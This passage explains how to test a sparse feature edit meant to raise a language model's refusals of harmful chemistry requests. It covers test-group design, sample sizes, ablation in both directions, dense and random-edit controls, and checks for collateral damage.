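| Refusals, other harmful requests | Rise | No change | Rise | Unclear |
| Refusals, harmless chemistry | No change | Rise | Rise | Unclear |
| Refusals, other harmless requests | No change | No change | Rise | Unclear |
| Mathematics and knowledge | No change | No change | No change | Fall |
| Random sparse edits of equal size | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Similar damage |

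Suppose the edit raises refusals from 60% to 85% for harmful chemistry requests and from 5% to 40% for harmless ones, but only from 60% to 62% for other harmful requests and from 5% to 6% for other harmless ones. These results closely match the chemistry explanation. On the original mix of prompts, the edit would have raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to about 80% while barely changing refusals of the cooking questions, and the developer might have released it.

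The number of prompts also matters. With 200 prompts in each group, a refusal rate of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a rise of 2 points is no evidence of an effect. If none of 200 harmless prompts produced a new refusal, the true rate of new refusals could still be as high as about 1.5%, which might be too high for a model with millions of users.

Testing on the four groups would not reveal a feature that only prepares the words "I can't help with that". The developer can catch this by changing the format, as with the tick-or-cross prompts. For example, the test could use harmful tasks that the model must decline by choosing an option from a menu.

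Editing the feature in both directions also helps, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does with artificial activations. If the model uses the feature to recognise harm, ablating the feature should reduce refusals of harmful requests on every topic, and forcing it on should make the model refuse harmless requests too. The paper divides the change in the target by the average change in everything else. If refusals fell by 30 points and other measured behaviours moved by an average of 2, the ratio would be 15. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the edit disrupts the model generally. If ablation has no effect, the feature may still belong to a mechanism that has a backup.

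Next, the developer should compare the fix with a dense edit in the same layer, adjusted to produce the same rise in refusals of harmful requests. If the sparse edit causes fewer unwanted refusals and less damage to other abilities, it is the better fix. If the dense edit does equally well, sparsity offers no practical advantage, although both edits may still act on the right mechanism. When the sparse edit changes several features, a second dense edit restricted to those features' subspace is worth adding. With a single feature, that subspace has only one direction.

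The random sparse edits should match the real one in layer, number of features and how much they change the activations. Matching only the number of features is not enough. In Luo and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-27B, ablating 1,600 random features changed the activations by a relative size of only 0.02, compared with 0.28 for the selected ones. If the developer optimised the strength of the real edit, they should do the same for the random edits, since Wang and Veitch found that this can make random locations work just as well. An edit no better than random would beat all 19 random edits about one time in 20.

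One broad test is not enough to check whether a fix has damaged unrelated abilities. Ablating 1,600 random features in Gemma-2-9B hardly changed its score on a general knowledge test but reduced its mathematics score from 70% to 38%. The developer should therefore test several abilities, look for incoherent text, and have a person read a sample of the answers that the automated judges count as successes.

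Real results may not match any one column. If refusals rose by 25 points for harmful chemistry, 15 for other harmful requests and 10 for harmless chemistry, the feature might represent both harmful intent and chemistry. The developer could then add a second feature to cancel the chemistry component, which would make the edit larger but probably better. The revised edit would need new test prompts, because the developer used the old ones to choose it.
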